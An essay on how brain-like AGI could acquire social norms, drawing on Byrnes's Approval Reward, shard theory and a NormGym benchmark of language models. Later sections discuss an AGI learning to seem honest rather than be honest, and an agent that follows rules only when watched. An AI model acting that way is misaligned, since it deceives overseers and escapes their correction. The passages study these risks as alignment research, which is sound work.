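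In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with random connections and learns everything a person comes to know. The Steering Subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that supply innate drives, such as those that make pain unpleasant and eating when hungry pleasant. In the reinforcement learning equation, the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward r, and the Learning Subsystem learns how to get it.

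Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards. A brain-like AGI's code would have a slot for a reward function, and programmers could put anything in it. If they put in the wrong thing, he expects the AGI to be callously indifferent to people.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) places human social instincts in the Steering Subsystem, partly on the basis of rodent studies in which groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, control innate social reactions. It is less clear whether the same holds for humans. Evolutionary psychologists who think genes also build specialised parts of the cortex would reject the division between an innate Steering Subsystem and a cortex that learns from scratch.

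### Rewarding a concept that has to be learned

Suppose a girl is delighted to hear that her teacher thought she was kind to a new classmate. Her delight depends on concepts she has learned, such as "teacher" and "kind". Those concepts correspond to different patterns of connections in each brain, so genes can't simply wire pleasure to them. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory, conclude that genes can't hardcode many human values. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) points out that researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network. Locating the concept of death in a brain would be similarly hard for genes, so they probably can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid.

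According to shard theory, complex values grow out of simple rewards instead. In an example from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. This is close to Heyes's account of the toddler who learns to share because she gets hugs. The podcast AXRP (2023), which interviewed Pope, explains that shard theory focuses on what such learning has in common with AI training.

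Turner's argument works well against direct wiring, but genes might reach a learned concept indirectly. Byrnes proposes that they do it in four steps.

1. The brainstem has crude inherited detectors for things like faces, voices and scuttling spiders. They make mistakes, such as reacting to centipedes.
2. Small learning circuits, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, learn which thoughts go with a detector's reaction. After a few real spiders, the words "there's a spider behind you" are enough to cause alarm. In the same way, merely thinking about a person comes to activate the circuit that responds to people.
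3. The detector also pulls attention to whatever set it off. Someone who was daydreaming about lunch when the spider appeared therefore learns to fear spiders and not lunch.
4. Another predictor learns from the girl's own life which thoughts go with feeling pleased. When she notices her father, her attention briefly turns away from her own body. If she thinks he looks pleased, the predictor responds to that thought. Together with the signal that she is thinking about a person, this tells the Steering Subsystem that someone else is pleased.

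The Steering Subsystem can then turn the other person's apparent feelings into a reward. In simplified form:

reward = importance × friendliness × how the other person seems to feel

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If the girl's father has an importance of 1, a friendliness of 0.8 and a pleasure of 0.5, she gets a reward of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same pleasure in an equally important rival with a friendliness of −0.8 gives her a reward of −0.4, so she resents it.

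This circuit makes her care how other people feel, but not yet what they think of her. According to Byrnes, she comes to care about their opinion because the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks her in the eye or speaks to her, which is usually when that person is thinking about her. She therefore learns to value people being pleased with her in particular. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and it requires no inherited concept of approval.

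The proposal shows that Turner's problem may have a solution, but it doesn't show that the brain uses this one. Byrnes is very confident about the first two steps but calls his specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". Nobody has identified the neurons in these circuits, and he suggests looking for them by finding the cells that detect faces and studying the cells those connect to.

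Byrnes and the shard theorists both think people learn complex values from rewards, and differ mainly over how elaborate the inherited rewards are. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, guesses that describing the inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. Heritable differences in values don't refute either view, because genes that made a friend's smile more rewarding could make people value friendship more without containing any description of friendship.

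### From approval to norms

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) uses Approval Reward to explain why people follow norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy the customs of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds because they care much more about impressing the seventeen-year-olds. Imagined approval can also be rewarding, so a girl who picks up litter in an empty park can get a small reward from picturing how someone she admires would react. Byrnes thinks most people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, though that number is a guess. He also thinks it is the source of pride. He concedes that the pull may be very weak when people are sure they won't get caught.

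Enforcement is harder to explain. A reader objected that punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, which nobody could learn if nobody punished. Byrnes replied that anger starts for other reasons. In his example, two sisters want different dinners, and each starts to treat the other as an enemy. Everyone learns that people get angry at what they dislike, so a girl who admires an honest friend can show that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how one sister comes to count as an enemy to the other.

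On this account, people inherit nothing specific to norms. That makes the account closer to Heyes's view than to Sripada and Stich's, although the circuit would be a substantial addition to her genetic starter kit. Sripada and Stich propose an execution mechanism that makes people want to follow any norm they have stored. But "guests take off their shoes" and "guests arrive at eight" are both learned, so an inherited mechanism would need some way to tell that the first is a norm and the second is just a fact. Sripada and Stich could reply that the brain stores norms separately, but then they would have to explain how the right thoughts get into that store. Approval Reward avoids this difficulty because it responds to people's feelings, whatever the rule.

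### What to build and what to teach

The table shows how the two views apply to each part of norm psychology. On either view, the AGI would have to learn the local rules from people.

| Ability | What to build in if humans inherit it | What to build in if humans learn it | What upbringing must then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | A process that detects signs of a norm and infers what it requires | General learning and attention to people | Years of talk about what people expect and allow |
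| Compliance | A link that makes the AGI want to follow any norm it has stored | A reward for approval | Approval that reliably follows compliance |
| Enforcement | A detector for violations, with anger and an urge to punish | Possibly nothing more | People who object to violations, and others who approve when they do |
| Imitation | A code that matches movements the AGI sees to its own | The ability to link sights with movements | Partners who copy the AGI, or mirrors |
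| Mindreading | Concepts of belief and desire | Accurate expectations about behaviour, and the ability to learn language | Conversation about what people think and want |

Some of these parts matter less for an AGI than for a child. An AGI without a body has no movements to match, and it could read more conversation about people's thoughts than any child hears. Designers might also want to leave some parts out. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) splits the circuit's effects into four rewards. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward apply to friends. Schadenfreude Reward makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward makes them want to pick fights.

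Byrnes would prefer to omit the last two. An AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims, but it might lack the motive that Byrnes himself says gets punishment started. It might also misjudge people. The circuit uses the learner's own feelings to interpret other people's, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it.

Both sides grant that people inherit some social motivation. So even if Heyes is right and designers have fewer parts to build, they still need to include social rewards in the reward function. An AGI that didn't find smiles rewarding could learn every rule in a village and follow only those that served its other goals.

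A shorter list may be no easier to build, because nobody yet knows how to build a reward for approval. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored the signals that drive learning much less. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests letting the AGI watch people, for example on YouTube, until it forms concepts of their emotions. Programmers would then search for those concepts inside the AGI and connect them to rewards. A detailed model of human emotions would help, but nobody has one, and Byrnes isn't sure whether the fragments that exist would be enough.

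If norm psychology is learned, how an AGI turns out also depends more on its upbringing. With a built-in norm system, a bad upbringing would give the AGI bad rules. If Heyes is right, it could also leave the AGI unable to think in terms of rules and with no lasting wish to follow them. An AGI would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among people of roughly equal power, so even a perfect copy of human drives might develop differently.

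Unlike parents, designers could choose whose approval counts, but that choice gives them little control over how the AGI earns it. Suppose the AGI wants the approval of an engineer who values honesty. The engineer approves whenever the AGI seems honest, so the AGI learns to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is also easier to learn than honesty. He would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can combine with social drives to produce pride in finding and sharing the truth. He prefers this plan to the alternatives, though he expects it to fail too.

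Research on children can show which combination of inheritance and upbringing makes people care about norms, but other combinations might work for machines. Engineers could build in something that children have to learn, or train a machine to acquire something that children inherit.

### What artificial learners show

Simulated agents can learn to follow and enforce norms without any mechanism that evolved for the purpose. In 2022, Raphael Köster and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in a world where one kind of berry was poisonous but had a delayed effect. Agents learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it. The group did better still when a harmless berry was also banned, because agents got more practice at enforcement.

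In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can work out an unfamiliar norm from other people's behaviour. A newcomer joins five to nine others in a simulated place, such as a café or post office, that has a hidden rule. At least one of the others breaks the rule while the newcomer is learning, and anyone who breaks it gets a red cross for one step. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so that models can't rely on customs they have read about. A rule might forbid a certain door or require a queue to zigzag. After 200 steps, the researchers test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the rule. The table shows how often newcomers finished their task without a violation in a layout they had already seen.

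| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

The human figure covers only 25 of the rules and takes the best performance on each, so a typical person would probably score lower. Opus 5 did almost as well in layouts it had not seen, at 51.3 percent. The models mostly had trouble finding the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed it once it had the rule.

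Models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly anything from watching people comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it was forbidden to move close to members of another group. It saw others do so 173 times without a penalty, but revised this belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own mistakes. Extra training raised a small model's success on new rules from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from what others did.

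A nativist might say that the models lack the mechanism for acquiring norms that humans inherit. Heyes could answer that the human participants were adults with decades of practice. Another possibility is that the models lost most of the evidence from compliant behaviour, because they had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else. Researchers could check this by giving the models a full record. Newer models may also do better.

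Language models have done well on some mindreading tests too. In 2024, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, now an old model, solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman had found that an even older model failed when he changed small details in such stories, such as making a container transparent. Passing the standard version is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to read minds.

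These results are relevant to the poverty of the stimulus argument. If a general-purpose learner can learn norms and how to reason about false beliefs from text, the text must contain enough information to learn them. This supports Heyes's view that conversation passes on much of this knowledge. But language models train on vastly more language than a child hears, so the results can't show that a child's surroundings contain enough information.

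### Knowing norms and caring about them

Language models also often act as if they cared about norms. They tend to be polite and may object to cruelty. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes attributes such behaviour largely to imitation. The people who wrote the training text wanted approval and took pride in keeping rules, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns to behave similarly. The text therefore contains the effects of human drives as well as information about norms. A well-behaved language model doesn't show that a learner would come to care about norms without human drives or human behaviour to imitate. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different kind of system, and takes no position on whether language models will keep behaving well.

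Agents that learn from rewards alone do what the rewards favour. In *NormGym*, the newcomer's reward is:

reward = task reward − λ × sanction

Here the sanction is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and the designers choose the penalty λ. Suppose following the rule requires a detour that loses the agent 3 points, and λ is 5. The agent does better by following the rule, because every violation brings the penalty. If the penalty came only when others noticed the violation, the agent would do better by following the rule only where the chance of getting caught was above 60 percent, so an agent that learned this perfectly would follow the rule around others but break it when alone.

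Byrnes considers a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows a rule. He expects the robot to want its owner to notice it following rules, rather than to take pride in following them. On Heyes's theory, following rules could become rewarding in itself, as standing up did for the Victorian child. But such a motive may fade once the rewards stop, and an intelligent AGI might quickly learn where it won't be rewarded. Approval Reward could last longer because it responds to the agent's own thoughts, including thoughts about what an absent friend would say.

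Even this might stop working as an AGI became more capable. If its designers keep updating its reactions to what is good or honest, new technologies will eventually create situations where the training signals no longer match what the designers intended. If they stop updating, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer fit. Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma.

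Byrnes is also unsure how far human decency depends on the risk of getting caught. People with unchecked power often behave badly, and an AGI might become so capable that nobody could catch it. But people sometimes stay honest even when a lie would upset nobody, because they think of themselves as honest. He concludes that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's drives and experience combine in the right way.
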